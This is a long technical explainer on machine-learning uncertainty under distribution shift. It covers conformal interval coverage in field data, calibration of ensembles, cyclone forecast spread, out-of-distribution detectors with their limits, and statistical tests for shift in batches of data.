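In the air-quality data, the relationship between sensor readings and carbon monoxide changes in winter, but few readings fall outside the earlier range. Lawal and colleagues measured the monthly coverage of four methods, using one random seed. On held-out hours from before December, coverage was between 93% and 97% for all four. From December to March it was, for example, 69% to 74% for the Gaussian process, 77% to 84% for the deep ensemble and 86% to 93% for conformalised quantile regression. Coverage dropped at once and stayed low, so validation on the autumn months would not have revealed the problem.

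The Gaussian process had some of the highest coverage in the extrapolation datasets but the lowest here. Its intervals widen as inputs get farther from the training inputs, and most winter readings are close to earlier ones.

An alarm that checks one feature at a time would therefore rarely go off. The classifier that estimates the density ratio uses all features together and detected a difference, since the effective sample size fell from 579 on the random split to 33. But colder air alone could cause that drop. The classifier cannot show whether the sensor still converts readings correctly, and if the sensor doesn't, a finite weight does not correct the interval.

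The new engine fault was harder to detect. The effective sample size was 367 for engines with the new fault and 344 on the random split, so it did not reveal the shift, although the method did abstain on 37% of cases. Split conformal prediction intervals still contained 94% of outcomes, but they were wide. Even on the random split, they spanned about two thirds of the range of remaining life, which Lawal and colleagues cap at 125 flight cycles. An 80-cycle interval is of little use to a planner, whichever fault the engine has.

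### Calibrating by engine and by row

The rule of keeping all of one engine's readings in the same set applies to calibration data too. If an analyst draws the calibration set at random from all rows, the model has already trained on most of the engines in it, so the calibration errors are too small and the intervals too narrow for a new engine. Lawal and colleagues measured the effect on engines absent from both sets, without any other shift:

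| Method | Coverage, by engine | Coverage, by row | Worst band, by engine | Worst band, by row | Width, by engine | Width, by row |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Split conformal | 96% | 90% | 90% | 78% | 0.66 | 0.50 |
| Conformalised quantile regression | 95% | 93% | 85% | 81% | 0.54 | 0.48 |
| Conformal Gaussian process | 96% | 91% | 91% | 80% | 0.74 | 0.52 |
| Weighted conformal | 95% | 94% | 86% | 81% | 0.54 | 0.49 |

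Splitting the data by row rather than by engine lowered coverage by up to 12 points in the worst band of remaining life. It also made the intervals narrower, so the faulty procedure looks better unless it is tested on new engines. The same applies to patients, sensors and any other unit that supplies several records.

### Why tuning did not carry over

Lawal and colleagues also checked whether settings that improved the Winkler score on validation data from the training side of each split improved it on the other side. The rank correlation between the two improvements was 0.33 on the random split and 0.40 under soft shift, but 0.04 under hard shift, where the tuned model beat the default settings 49% of the time.

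The individual effects of tuning were large and went in both directions. For the conformal Gaussian process, the kernel selected by tuning made the hard-shift score 419% worse on Naval and 60% better on Energy. The kernels differ mainly in how they behave away from the data, and validation cases from the training range give no information about that. An analyst who expects to extrapolate learns more from how much results vary across several kernels or network designs than from the result of the one that scores best in validation.

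Several features of the study limit how far its numbers generalise. It is a single preprint that uses one shift variable and one cutoff per dataset, with at most 3,000 training rows in each. Three datasets come from simulators and one from a towing tank, and only the air-quality data come from equipment left running in the field. The five seeds vary only the split and the starting weights on the same seven datasets, so they give little indication of how results would vary on other datasets. The trees fail because of how they work, and they should fail again wherever the outcome keeps changing past the training range. The 75% for the conformal Gaussian process could easily differ on other data.

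### Results from images and text

Gustafsson, Danelljan and Schön (2023), in *How Reliable is Your Regression Model's Uncertainty Under Real-World Distribution Shifts?*, found much the same with neural networks that predict a number from an image. They adjusted every method's intervals on validation images until exactly 90% of outcomes fell inside. In one test, the networks counted cells in synthetic microscope images, with 50 to 150 cells per image in training and 1 to 200 in the test. The intervals from an ensemble of five networks, each predicting a mean and a variance, covered about 90% of outcomes without the shift and about 59% with it. If the test counts are spread evenly, half the test images lie within the training range. If the intervals covered 90% of outcomes in that half, they would cover only about 28% in the other.

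Coverage fell step by step as Gustafsson and colleagues narrowed the range of training counts. On tissue images from another institution, most methods' intervals contained 55% to 70% of outcomes. Gustafsson and colleagues' adjustment adds a constant to each end of the interval rather than multiplying its width, so it is not quite the rescaling that Lawal and colleagues left untested. Their results still show that an ensemble's intervals can be far too narrow after a correction fitted on familiar data.

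The good reputation of ensembles under shift comes largely from *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* (Ovadia, Nado and colleagues, 2019), which compared classifiers on images with 16 kinds of damage at five strengths, and on text and advertising data. Classifiers give probabilities instead of intervals, so the paper measured calibration error, the average gap between a model's confidence and its accuracy. This error grew with the damage for every method. Temperature scaling, which divides a network's raw outputs by a constant chosen on validation data, worked well on undamaged images but got worse as the damage increased. Deep ensembles did best on most tasks, and an ensemble of five networks gave most of the benefit of an ensemble of fifty.

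Later studies mostly confirm the result on recalibration. In *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), temperature scaling fitted on clear satellite images barely changed one model's calibration error under simulated cloud, which was 0.400 before and 0.403 after. *Beyond Overconfidence* (2025) reports that under severe shift, such corrections can be worse than no correction.

The advantage of ensembles depends on how the networks are trained. *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?* (2025) still finds ensembles better calibrated than single image models. Seligmann, Becker and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond Deep Ensembles*, tested six of the WILDS datasets and found a clear benefit for image networks but none for text models fine-tuned from a pretrained network. They suspect that the members of a fine-tuned ensemble all start from nearly the same weights and end up making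 the same predictions. Both text tasks used one small model, DistilBERT, so the result might not hold for other text models. They also found that ensembles were usually just less confident than single models. This helps when the single model is overconfident, but if it is already well calibrated, the ensemble can be underconfident.

### Spread in cyclone forecasts

Weather forecasters have long estimated uncertainty from the spread of an ensemble, and newer probabilistic neural networks are designed to produce one. In *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?*, Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues (2026) tested three of these networks on 178 tropical cyclones that reached hurricane strength. For the 53 storms from 2025, they compared GenCast and FGN, both from Google DeepMind, with the ECMWF's physics-based ensemble.

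The spread was checked with rank histograms. Each ensemble had 49 members, which divide the possible wind speeds at a location into 50 ranks, from below every member to above every member. If the ensemble is well calibrated, the true wind is equally likely to fall in each rank, so it lies outside the whole ensemble 2/50 = 4% of the time. For the strongest wind at each location over the forecast, and for winds at intermediate lead times, the true wind fell outside the GenCast and FGN ensembles more often than that, mostly above every member. Both ensembles had too little spread, and their winds were somewhat too weak. The physics-based ensemble had too much spread, with the true wind falling near the middle too often. At long lead times all three looked well calibrated, but most of the storms had faded by then.

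The neural networks were much better at predicting where a storm would go. For about 90% of the 41 storms with enough matching tracks, FGN gave the observed positions a higher probability than the physics-based ensemble did. A forecaster could reasonably use FGN to decide which coast to warn while distrusting its upper limit on wind speed.

Some of this pattern could come from the choice of storms. Chalumeau and colleagues included only cyclones that reached hurricane strength, and the forecaster's dilemma implies that even a perfect ensemble would then appear to predict slightly weak winds. This selection can't explain why true winds also fell below every member too often, or why the physics-based ensemble had too much spread for the same storms. Most of these cyclones probably also resemble some storm in the training data, so the test is more about rare conditions than unseen ones. Since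 the ensemble had too little spread even here, the results give no reason to expect enough spread in unseen conditions.

### When the interval is too wide to use

Whether a widened interval is too wide depends on the decision. If a grid needs at least 420 megawatts from a plant tomorrow, an operator can act on an interval from 425 to 480 because all of it lies above 420. An interval from 410 to 430 is much narrower but leaves open whether the plant will produce enough. The operator can write down in advance which intervals lead to a clear action and what to do with the rest. For cases where the method abstains, Lawal and colleagues list a conservative default, an engineering margin, human review and a new measurement as options, and physical constraints as another source of information.

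**A conservative default** is an action that is acceptable whatever the outcome, such as buying reserve power or taking an engine out of service early. It needs no further information and can run automatically. The expense recurs every time the model abstains, so a default suits cases where abstentions are rare. An unbounded interval gives no lower limit to plan for, so the default has to be based on something else, such as the lowest output the plant was built to sustain.

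A physical constraint can replace an unbounded interval with a finite one. If the plant's output changes by at most 3 megawatts per degree and errors at the edge of the data stay within 8 megawatts, the interval's half-width four degrees beyond the recorded range is 8 + 3 × 4 = 20 megawatts. This interval depends on the engineer's figure of 3 megawatts per degree, so the operator should record who supplied it and on what evidence.

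**A new measurement** is the only one of these that adds data from the new regime. Split conformal prediction needs at least 19 labelled cases for a finite 95% interval, and with exactly 19, the interval's half-width is the largest of their errors. In the air-quality example, a reference instrument could have been placed next to the sensor in early December. Coverage stayed at a similar level from December to March, so a few weeks of paired readings might have been enough to recalibrate for the winter. Readings from 19 consecutive hours would have been too alike. A plant operator can't measure a heatwave before it comes, but can log the first hot hours and recalibrate before the next heatwave.

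**Human review** helps if the reviewer has information the model lacks, such as an engine's maintenance history or a neighbouring plant's plans. A reviewer who sees only the model's inputs has no better basis for extrapolating than the model. Review also takes time. At the average abstention rate of 85% that Lawal and colleagues found under hard shift, a system that makes 1,000 predictions a day would send 850 of them to people. If they can review only 50, the other 800 need one of the other three routes, which the operator has to choose in advance.

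## Deciding whether a single input lies outside the training data

An operator can abstain on an unfamiliar input or send it for review only if a check flags it, usually before anyone knows the outcome. The simplest checks compare the input's measured variables with their values in the training data. Others use the internal signals of a neural network, and researchers have tested these mostly on images. For these checks, out-of-distribution (OOD) usually means that an image shows a class of object absent from the training data.

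All of these checks look only at the input, so they can't detect a conditional shift like the winter change in the air-quality sensor.

### Checks on measured variables

A range check flags an input if any variable falls outside its limits in the training data. It takes very little computation, and the operator can see which variable caused the flag. However, it misses unusual combinations of ordinary values.

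Suppose a machine has two temperature sensors whose standardised readings each have mean 0 and variance 1, with a correlation of 0.9. If each sensor's training readings run from −3 to 3, the points (2, 2) and (2, −2) both pass the range check. The sensors often both read hot, as at (2, 2), but one almost never reads hot while the other reads cold, as at (2, −2).

The Mahalanobis distance allows for the correlation. With mean μ and covariance matrix Σ, it is

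D(x) = √[(x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ)].

For two standardised variables with correlation ρ, this becomes

D² = (x₁² − 2ρx₁x₂ + x₂²) / (1 − ρ²).

At (2, 2), D² = (4 − 7.2 + 4) / 0.19 ≈ 4.2, so the distance is 2.1. At (2, −2), D² = (4 + 7.2 + 4) / 0.19 = 80, so the distance is 8.9. The difference between the two readings has a standard deviation of 0.45, so the difference of 4 at (2, −2) is 8.9 standard deviations. If the readings are normally distributed, about 12% of ordinary points lie further out than (2, 2) and practically none lie as far out as (2, −2).

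The Mahalanobis distance treats the data as a single oval cloud. Suppose a plant has equal numbers of records from winter days near 0 °C and summer days near 25 °C, but none from spring. A day at 12.5 °C is at the mean, so its Mahalanobis distance is zero. The distance to the nearest training case reveals the gap, because the closest recorded day is about 12 degrees away. But nearest-neighbour distance depends on the scale of each variable, and a variable with no effect on the outcome counts as much as one that determines it.

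### The area of applicability

Environmental scientists often train a model on samples from a limited number of sites, then use it to map a continent or the whole world. Meyer and Pebesma (2021), in *Predicting into unknown space*, developed a nearest-neighbour check for such maps. They define a model's area of applicability as the area for which it could learn the relevant relationships from the training data and where its cross-validation error should hold on average. Cross-validation divides the data into parts called folds and predicts each fold with a model trained on the others.

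The method has six steps:

1. Standardise each variable with its mean and standard deviation in the training data.
2. Multiply it by its importance in the fitted model, such as the increase in error after shuffling its values.
3. Find the distance from the new location to the nearest training point in these weighted variables.
4. Divide by the average distance between pairs of training points. The result is the dissimilarity index.
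5. Compute the same index for every training point, using the nearest training point from a different fold.
6. Discard the training indices that are more than 1.5 interquartile ranges above the 75th percentile. The largest one left is the threshold.

For example, if the nearest training point is 2.46 away and the average distance is 2.29, the index is 1.07. If the middle half of the training indices runs from 0.1 to 0.3, step 6 discards any above 0.3 + 1.5 × 0.2 = 0.6. The threshold is then at most 0.6, so the new location, with an index of 1.07, is outside the area.

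Meyer and Pebesma (2020) tested an earlier version on 972 simulated mapping tasks in Europe. This version used the 95th percentile of the training indices as the threshold. They generated the outcome from climate variables, so they knew its true value everywhere, and trained random forests on 25 to 100 sites. The prediction error matched the cross-validation error on average inside the area of applicability but was much larger outside it. In one task with 50 sites, the typical error was 0.07 inside the area and 0.38 outside, compared with a cross-validation error of 0.08. The index had a correlation of 0.71 with the size of the true error, or 0.62 without the importance weights. The spread of the forest's individual trees, a common measure of uncertainty, did not match the pattern of errors.

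The choice of folds changes both the expected error and the area where it applies. Meyer and Pebesma also placed 500 training points in 50 tight clusters. With random folds, the cross-validation error was 0.021, and the area was small because nearly every training point had a close neighbour in another fold. When they left out whole clusters instead, the cross-validation error was 0.039 and the area was much larger. The true errors inside the two areas were 0.024 and 0.043, so each estimate was about right for its own area. An analyst who quoted 0.021 for the larger area would understate the error by about half.

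In these simulations the variables almost completely determined the outcome, so most of the error came from gaps in the training data. When the variables predict the outcome poorly, the index will be less closely related to the error. A high index doesn't prove that a prediction is wrong, since the model may happen to extrapolate correctly. Taking the logarithm of a variable can move the boundary of the area, even though it barely changes a random forest's predictions.

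Another weakness is that a single isolated training point can bring its whole neighbourhood inside the area. Schumacher, Knoth and colleagues (2025), in *Estimation of local training data point densities*, address this by measuring the density of training data at each location, which *The CAST package for training and assessment of spatial prediction models* (2024) describes as the number of training points within the threshold distance of the location. A location with one such point and a location with 50 are both inside the area, but the prediction for the second has much more support.

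### Why these checks weaken with many variables

Suppose a check compares each of 100 statistically independent input variables with limits that contain 98% of that variable's ordinary values. Only 0.98¹⁰⁰ ≈ 13% of ordinary inputs fall within every limit, so the check flags the other 87%. To let 95% through, each pair of limits must contain about 99.95% of values. For normally distributed variables, this moves the limits from 2.3 to 3.5 standard deviations from the mean. The check then no longer flags an input for being 3 standard deviations from the mean on the one variable that matters.

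The Mahalanobis distance combines the variables into one number, which avoids a separate limit for each variable but can hide an extreme value in one of them. With 100 independent normal variables, the squared distance D² averages 100 for ordinary inputs, and 5% of them exceed 124. If one variable is 5 standard deviations out and the rest are ordinary, D² averages 99 + 25 = 124, so a cutoff of 124 misses the input slightly more than half the time. A range check on that variable alone would catch it every time. The distance also requires a covariance matrix with 5,050 separate entries, which the analyst can't estimate well from a few hundred cases.

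Nearest-neighbour distances also become less informative as the number of variables grows, because the distances become similar. The squared distance between two random points with d independent standard normal variables has mean 2d and standard deviation √(8d). The standard deviation is as large as the mean for d = 2 but only 14% of it for d = 100. When d is large, even the nearest of many training cases is not much closer than a typical one.

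Real variables are usually correlated, which makes the problem less severe. Checking only the variables that drive the outcome also helps. The area of applicability partly does this by weighting variables by importance, though Meyer and Pebesma say the weighting lacks a formal statistical argument.

### The convex hull of the training data

A more ambitious check is whether the new input lies within the convex hull of the training data, the set of all weighted averages of the training points. In two dimensions, this is the area inside a rubber band stretched around the points. Many people call prediction inside the hull interpolation and prediction outside it extrapolation.

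*Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation* (Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun, 2021) argues that nearly every prediction from high-dimensional data is an extrapolation, meaning that the input lies outside the convex hull of the training data. It cites a theorem for points drawn uniformly from a ball in d dimensions. As d grows, the probability that a new point lies in the hull of N earlier ones tends to 1 if N is above 2^(d/2)/d and to 0 if N is below it. For d = 100, that threshold is about 11 trillion points.

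They found the same pattern in a network's internal features. An ImageNet-trained network called ResNet-18 turns each image into 512 numbers. Balestriero and colleagues kept 10, 20 or 30 of these at random and measured how many test images fell inside the hull of the training images:

| Images | 10 features | 20 features | 30 features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 95% | 52% | 14% |
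| Small photographs (CIFAR) | 92% | 21% | 0% |
| ImageNet | 90% | 26% | 1% |

These were ordinary ImageNet test images, which networks classify well, yet a hull check on 30 features would flag 99% of them. The check is even less useful when there are more variables than training cases, because the hull is then flat, like a sheet of paper in a room, and almost no new point lies exactly on it (*Modeling Generalization in Machine Learning*, 2020).

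In the theorem, the new point comes from the same distribution as the others, so it lies inside the support, and falling outside the hull is not evidence of shift. An input inside the hull may still be unsafe to predict on, like the 12.5 °C day in the gap between winter and summer. Balestriero and colleagues conclude that whether an input lies in the hull is a poor guide to accuracy. This is consistent with the failures on strong cyclones and hot days, which occurred because the training data lacked those regimes.

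An input's distance from the convex hull of the training data is more informative than whether it lies inside the hull. *Deep Learning Generalization and the Convex Hull of Training Sets* (2021) reports that real test images lie outside the hull but much closer to it than images with randomly shuffled pixels.

### Detectors built on neural networks

An ImageNet photograph has about 150,000 pixel values, far too many for the direct checks. Most detectors for images instead use what a trained classifier computes. For each input x, the network produces a list of features e(x) in its second-to-last layer, and from these a raw score f_c(x), or logit, for each class c. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities:

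p_c(x) = exp(f_c(x)) / Σⱼ exp(fⱼ(x)).

Four common scores are:

| Score | Formula | Sign of an unfamiliar input |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax probability | max over c of p_c(x) | Low |
| Energy | −log Σ_c exp(f_c(x)) | High |
| Feature distance (Mahalanobis) | min over c of (e(x) − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (e(x) − μ_c) | High |
| Generative likelihood | −log p(x) | High |

Here μ_c is the average of the features for class c, and Σ is their covariance. The generative score comes from a separate model that learns the distribution of the inputs themselves.

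The softmax probability depends only on the differences between logits. With three classes, the logits (10, 5, 5) and (2, −3, −3) both give a maximum probability of 98.7%. Their energies are −10.0 and −2.0, so the second input is rated less familiar by the energy score. This helps detect unfamiliar images if they tend to produce low logits for every class, which is common but not guaranteed.

### Setting a threshold and measuring a detector

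The operator sets the threshold using inputs from the training distribution that the model has not trained on. With 999 such inputs, the operator can rank them by score from most to least familiar and flag any new input that scores as less familiar than the 950th. By the ranking argument behind conformal prediction, this flags 5% of inputs from the training distribution on average. The method requires no unfamiliar examples, but it doesn't measure how many unfamiliar inputs the detector will catch.

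Researchers test how well a detector works with a benchmark set of unfamiliar inputs. They often report AUROC, the same measure as the AUC in the section on subgroups. Here it is the probability that the detector rates a random unfamiliar input as less familiar than a random familiar one. A value of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect separation.

A high AUROC can still mean many misses at a practical threshold. If the scores of familiar and unfamiliar inputs follow normal curves with equal spread, the detection rate at 5% false alarms is:

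| AUROC | Unfamiliar inputs detected |
|---|---|
| 0.80 | 32% |
| 0.90 | 57% |
| 0.95 | 75% |
| 0.99 | 95% |

So a detector with an AUROC of 0.90, which sounds good, could miss more than two in five unfamiliar inputs.

### Which detectors do best

*OpenOOD v1.5* (2023) is a standard benchmark for these detectors, with results for nearly 40 methods on ImageNet. *One Model, Many Behaviors* (Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger, 2026) used the OpenOOD software to test 21 detectors on 56 image classifiers. All 56 were ResNet-50 models trained on the same images, but in different ways. The eight test sets of unfamiliar images ranged from objects similar to ImageNet's classes to handwritten digits and artificial images.

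SCALE, which rescales the network's internal activations before computing an energy score, had the best average rank, 5.15 out of 21. GRAM, a 2020 method that uses statistics from many layers of the network, averaged 6.54. The 95% intervals around the two ranks overlap, and three other methods (NNGuide, ASH and fDBD) were also near the top. Maximum softmax probability was among the lower-ranked methods.

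No detector was best for every classifier. The type of unfamiliar image accounted for 34% of the variation in AUROC, and the pairing of classifier and detector accounted for 21%. SCALE did best on classifiers with standard training, the kind developers usually use to test such methods. GRAM and fDBD lost only about two points on average when Krumpl and colleagues moved from the standard classifier to the others. For a classifier with unusual training, they recommend detectors based on distances or feature statistics, such as GRAM or the distance to the nearest neighbours in feature space (KNN).

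Krumpl and colleagues also tested the common belief that more accurate classifiers are better at detecting unfamiliar inputs. Among models no more accurate than the standard one (76.2%), detection tended to improve with accuracy (rank correlation 0.38). Among more accurate models, the correlation was slightly negative (−0.08). Some techniques that raise accuracy, such as training on blends of two images, compress the network's features and make familiar and unfamiliar images overlap more.

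The ranking is an imperfect guide to practice. For detectors with adjustable settings, the researchers chose the settings using a validation set that included unfamiliar images, which an operator may not have. ResNet-50 is also an old design. A smaller test on vision transformers, a newer type of network, supported the main findings, but the exact ranking may not carry over.

### Uncertainty and distance are not origin

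Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* that better scores will not solve the underlying problem, because existing methods do not measure whether an input came from a different distribution. Softmax and energy scores measure how uncertain the classifier is about which known label to give, and feature distance measures whether the features are unusual. Training a classifier also does not require it to learn features that would distinguish inputs from a different distribution.

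In one experiment, a network learned to recognise airplanes, cats and trucks with 95% accuracy. When it was then shown dogs, their features overlapped almost entirely with those of cats, because telling cats from airplanes and trucks doesn't require the features that separate cats from dogs. The Mahalanobis detector had an AUROC of 0.537, barely better than chance. A smaller network, trained only on cars and trucks, classified many dogs as trucks with the same confidence as it had for real trucks.

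Li and colleagues tested how much of the problem a better detector could fix by building an "oracle" for networks trained on ImageNet. The oracle was a linear classifier trained on the features of both familiar and unfamiliar images, so it had information that no real detector has. It still could not clearly separate ImageNet from ImageNet-OOD, a set of images from classes that are similar to ImageNet's but not included in it. With the largest network they tested, which was trained on internet-scale data, the oracle's AUROC was more than 5 points below perfect. This error is a reasonable estimate of the limit for any method based on those features, but Li and colleagues go slightly too far in calling it irreducible, since a non-linear classifier might separate some images that a linear one can't.

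Real detectors did much worse than the oracle, largely because they gave weight to irrelevant features. When Li and colleagues used the unfamiliar images to select the most useful directions in feature space, the Mahalanobis detector's AUROC rose by more than 10 points on average. But the best directions for one unfamiliar set made detection worse on others, so an operator can't make this selection without knowing what kind of unfamiliar input will arrive.

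Uncertainty scores are also high for some familiar images. Many ImageNet photographs show several objects, so the classifier spreads its probability over several labels. The AUROC for separating these photographs from ImageNet-OOD was only about 0.6. Across 14 networks and three unfamiliar image sets, a softmax threshold that accepted 95% of familiar images also accepted 66.5% of unfamiliar ones.

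Several popular remedies had problems of their own:

- Training the classifier to be uncertain on a collection of outliers improved detection on most benchmarks. It also cut accuracy by over 10% on altered images of known classes, which the classifier should have handled.
- Adding an "other" class worked only if its training examples resembled the later unfamiliar inputs. A network that had cups and skyscrapers as its "other" examples recognised bottles and cans as unfamiliar, but not hamsters or mice.
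- Bayesian methods measure how unsure a model is about its own parameters. This uncertainty shrinks as familiar data accumulate, and in one test detection got worse with more training data.

### When likely error matters more than origin

For choosing which inputs a person should review, a score that rises with the chance of error may be more useful than a perfect test of whether an input lies outside the training data. Such a test would flag a chest X-ray from a new scanner even if the model classifies it correctly, which wastes a radiologist's time, and could miss an ambiguous X-ray from the usual scanner that needs a second look.

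The results of Krumpl and colleagues give this reply some support. They measured how well three detectors separated the classifier's own mistakes on familiar images from its correct answers, and how well they separated unfamiliar images from each of those groups. The table gives the AUROC in per cent:

| Detector | Mistakes from correct answers | Unfamiliar from correct answers | Unfamiliar from mistakes |
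|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax probability | 84.8 | 90.7 | 67.7 |
| KNN | 63.2 | 89.1 | 84.0 |
| GRAM | 50.0 | 89.7 | 89.7 |

GRAM is the best of the three at telling unfamiliar images from familiar ones, because its score doesn't depend on whether the classifier is right. For the same reason, it is useless for finding mistakes on familiar images. Softmax probability often fails to separate unfamiliar images from misclassified familiar ones, but this doesn't matter to an operator who wants to review both.

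The reply is weakest for new classes. When a classifier of cars and trucks is given an image of a dog, every answer it can give is wrong, so detecting that the image is unfamiliar also detects an error. The operator would therefore have accepted a wrong answer for each of the 66.5% of unfamiliar images that passed the softmax threshold. Softmax probability is a reasonable way to flag doubtful inputs from known classes, but an operator who expects new classes also needs a feature-based detector. If each method has a 5% false-alarm rate and their false alarms are independent, together they flag almost 10% of ordinary inputs.

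### Why likelihood can mislead

A generative model estimates p(x), the probability density of the training inputs, and a low estimate can suggest that an input lies outside the training data. This test is unreliable because such models sometimes assign higher likelihood to unfamiliar images than to familiar ones. *Beyond Binary Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Jaziri, Rogmann and colleagues, 2026) attributes this partly to the sensitivity of likelihood to low-level image statistics.

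A simpler example, which Li and colleagues also use, shows that the problem can arise even with a perfect model. With 100 independent standard normal variables, nearly all samples lie about √100 = 10 units from the origin, because all 100 values are very unlikely to be close to zero. Yet the density is highest at the origin, where it is e⁵⁰ times its value at a typical sample. An input of all zeros, perhaps from a dead sensor, would therefore get the highest possible likelihood score, although no ordinary input looks like it.

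One response is to flag atypical inputs, such as those at an unusual distance from the origin. This catches the dead sensor, but the analyst has to choose the right property in advance. A check on the average of the 100 values would miss the dead sensor, because that average is close to zero for ordinary inputs too.

Likelihood also depends on details that may not matter. Suppose cats and dogs are equally common in the training data, but there are 1,000 breeds of dog and 10 of cat. A model that learns the frequency of each breed gives a typical dog a hundredth of the likelihood of a typical cat, so dogs look less familiar.

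By Bayes' rule, the odds that an input is unfamiliar are proportional to

p(x ∣ unfamiliar) / p(x ∣ familiar),

which is a density ratio. A generative model of the training data supplies only the denominator. Li and colleagues illustrate the consequences with familiar inputs from a normal distribution with mean 0 and unfamiliar ones from a normal distribution with mean 2, both with standard deviation 1. The likelihood of the correct model flags values far from 0 in either direction, which works out to an AUROC of 0.86. Simply flagging high values has an AUROC of 0.92, but nobody could know that high values are the right ones to flag without knowing about the unfamiliar inputs.

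### What no detector can learn from familiar data alone

Any detector that reduces an input to one number has blind spots. Suppose a detector scores two standardised, independent normal readings by their distance from the origin. If a fault makes one sensor report negative readings as positive, half the inputs change but their distances stay the same, so the detector flags faulty inputs no more often than ordinary ones. Building on earlier work, Jaziri and colleagues prove that, under mild conditions, for any single score, at least two other distributions produce the same distribution of scores as the training data. Their method computes several statistics at different stages of a generative model's output, which reduces the number of blind spots and can help to identify the type of shift.

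Theorists have studied whether OOD detection is learnable in the probably approximately correct (PAC) sense. A task is PAC learnable if some method, given enough data, comes within any chosen margin of the best possible performance with any chosen probability below 1. Fang and colleagues proved in 2022 that OOD detection is not PAC learnable in general. In *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*, Fang, Li and Liu (2024) give a necessary condition for learnability and several impossibility theorems, but note that the theorems' conditions may not hold in some practical cases.

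In an example with invented numbers, ordinary temperature readings have mean 20 °C and standard deviation 5 °C, and a faulty sensor reads either 10 degrees too high or 10 degrees too low. As in the argument about two functions, the operator can't tell from the training data which fault to expect. If the operator knew, the best rule with 5% false alarms would flag readings above 28.2 °C for the first fault or below 11.8 °C for the second, and would detect 64% of faulty readings in either case. A rule that flags both high and low readings, with the same false-alarm rate, detects only 52%.

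Learning to detect out-of-distribution inputs requires an assumption about how unfamiliar inputs relate to familiar ones or about the set of rules the detector may use. Garov and Chaudhuri (2025) show in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection* that several negative results become positive under a weaker standard, non-uniform learnability, which allows the amount of data needed to depend on the unknown distribution. An operator may therefore be unable to tell in advance how much data is enough.

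### When unfamiliar inputs are rare, most alarms are false

Suppose that 1 input in 1,000 is unfamiliar, and that a detector catches 95% of unfamiliar inputs and raises false alarms on 5% of familiar ones. That is far better than most of the detectors above. Out of 100,000 inputs:

| | Inputs | Alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Unfamiliar | 100 | 95 |
| Familiar | 99,900 | 4,995 |

Only 95 of the 5,090 alarms (about 2%) are correct, so an operator who investigates each one may soon stop checking them.

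A stricter threshold makes a larger share of alarms correct but misses more unfamiliar inputs. If the scores follow the normal curves used earlier, cutting the false-alarm rate to 0.1% lowers the detection rate from 95% to 58%, and 37% of the roughly 158 alarms are correct. If each of the original alarms instead went through a second, independent check with the same 95% and 5% rates, the two checks together would catch 90% of unfamiliar inputs, and 27% of the remaining alarms would be correct. However, two detectors that use the same network's features will tend to make the same mistakes, so the second check should use different information, such as the raw sensor readings or a technician's inspection.

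How likely an alarm is to be right also depends on the share of unfamiliar inputs. If a new type of fault spreads until 10% of inputs are unfamiliar, 68% of the original detector's alarms are right. The operator doesn't know that share, but can see the alarm rate rise from about 5% to 14%. Over a few hundred inputs, this rise is much stronger evidence of a shift than any single alarm, so operators also test whole batches.

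## Detecting shift in a batch of data and judging the damage

A batch of data can shift even if no single input is unusual. For example, half of a power plant's recent temperature readings may be above 25 °C, compared with a third of its training readings, even though each recent reading resembles some in the training data. A two-sample test can check for this kind of shift and doesn't require outcome data. It compares recent inputs with a sample from the training distribution and estimates how often chance alone would produce a difference at least as large as the one observed.

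### Comparing two samples

The reference sample should contain cases the model was not trained on, because a model's confidence is often higher on its training cases than on new ones. The sample should also match the recent data on any factor whose variation the operator knows to be harmless. For example, a plant that compares one week of January data with a full year of records will find a seasonal shift every January.

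The analyst then chooses a representation, the list of numbers that describes each case. A table with ten columns can go into the test as it is. An image has thousands of pixel values, so analysts usually compress it first. They can use an autoencoder, a network that reduces its input to a few numbers, or the class probabilities that the deployed classifier already produces.

The Kolmogorov–Smirnov (KS) test handles one number at a time. Let F(z) be the share of a sample's values at or below z. The KS distance is

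D = max over z of |F_reference(z) − F_recent(z)|.

If 60% of the reference temperatures but only 45% of the recent ones are at or below 20 °C, D is at least 0.15. With n reference cases and m recent ones, a difference is significant at level α if D exceeds approximately

√(−½ ln(α/2)) · √(1/n + 1/m).

At the 5% level, the first factor is 1.36, so the critical distance for two samples of 1,000 is 0.061. If each case has 32 numbers, the analyst runs one test per number, and the Bonferroni correction for 32 tests raises the critical distance to 0.085.

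Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) compares all the numbers at once. It defines the similarity of two cases as exp(−‖x − x′‖²/σ), where σ sets how fast similarity fades with distance, and then computes

MMD² = average similarity within the reference sample + average similarity within the recent sample − 2 × average similarity between the samples.

If the three averages are 0.50, 0.52 and 0.48, MMD² is 0.06. To judge whether that is large, the analyst pools the samples, repeatedly splits the cases at random into two new groups, and recalculates MMD² for each split. The difference is significant at the 5% level if fewer than 5% of the splits give 0.06 or more.

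A domain classifier, like the one that estimates the weights for weighted conformal prediction, is a model trained to distinguish reference cases from recent ones. The analyst trains it on half of each sample and tests it on the rest. With 500 test cases from each sample, its accuracy should be near 50% if there is no shift, and an accuracy above about 53% is significant evidence of one.

Separate KS tests, like range checks, miss changes in the relationships between variables. Suppose a technician connects one of two temperature sensors to the wrong machine, and their correlation falls from 0.9 to zero while each sensor's readings keep the same distribution. A KS test on either sensor can't detect this, but MMD or a flexible domain classifier can.

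### How many cases detection takes

Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton (2018), in *Failing Loudly*, compared these tests on handwritten digits (MNIST) and small photographs (CIFAR-10). They added noise to the images, rotated or shifted them, removed images of one class, or made small changes designed to fool the classifier. Most of these changes affected 10%, 50% or all of the images concerned. The table shows how often each method detected a shift at the 5% level, by the number of recent images:

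| Method | 10 | 100 | 1,000 | 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KS tests on the classifier's probabilities | 19% | 47% | 70% | 79% |
| KS tests on raw pixels | 3% | 36% | 54% | 72% |
| MMD on an untrained autoencoder's output | 20% | 43% | 61% | Not run |
| Domain classifier | 1% | 21% | 51% | 67% |

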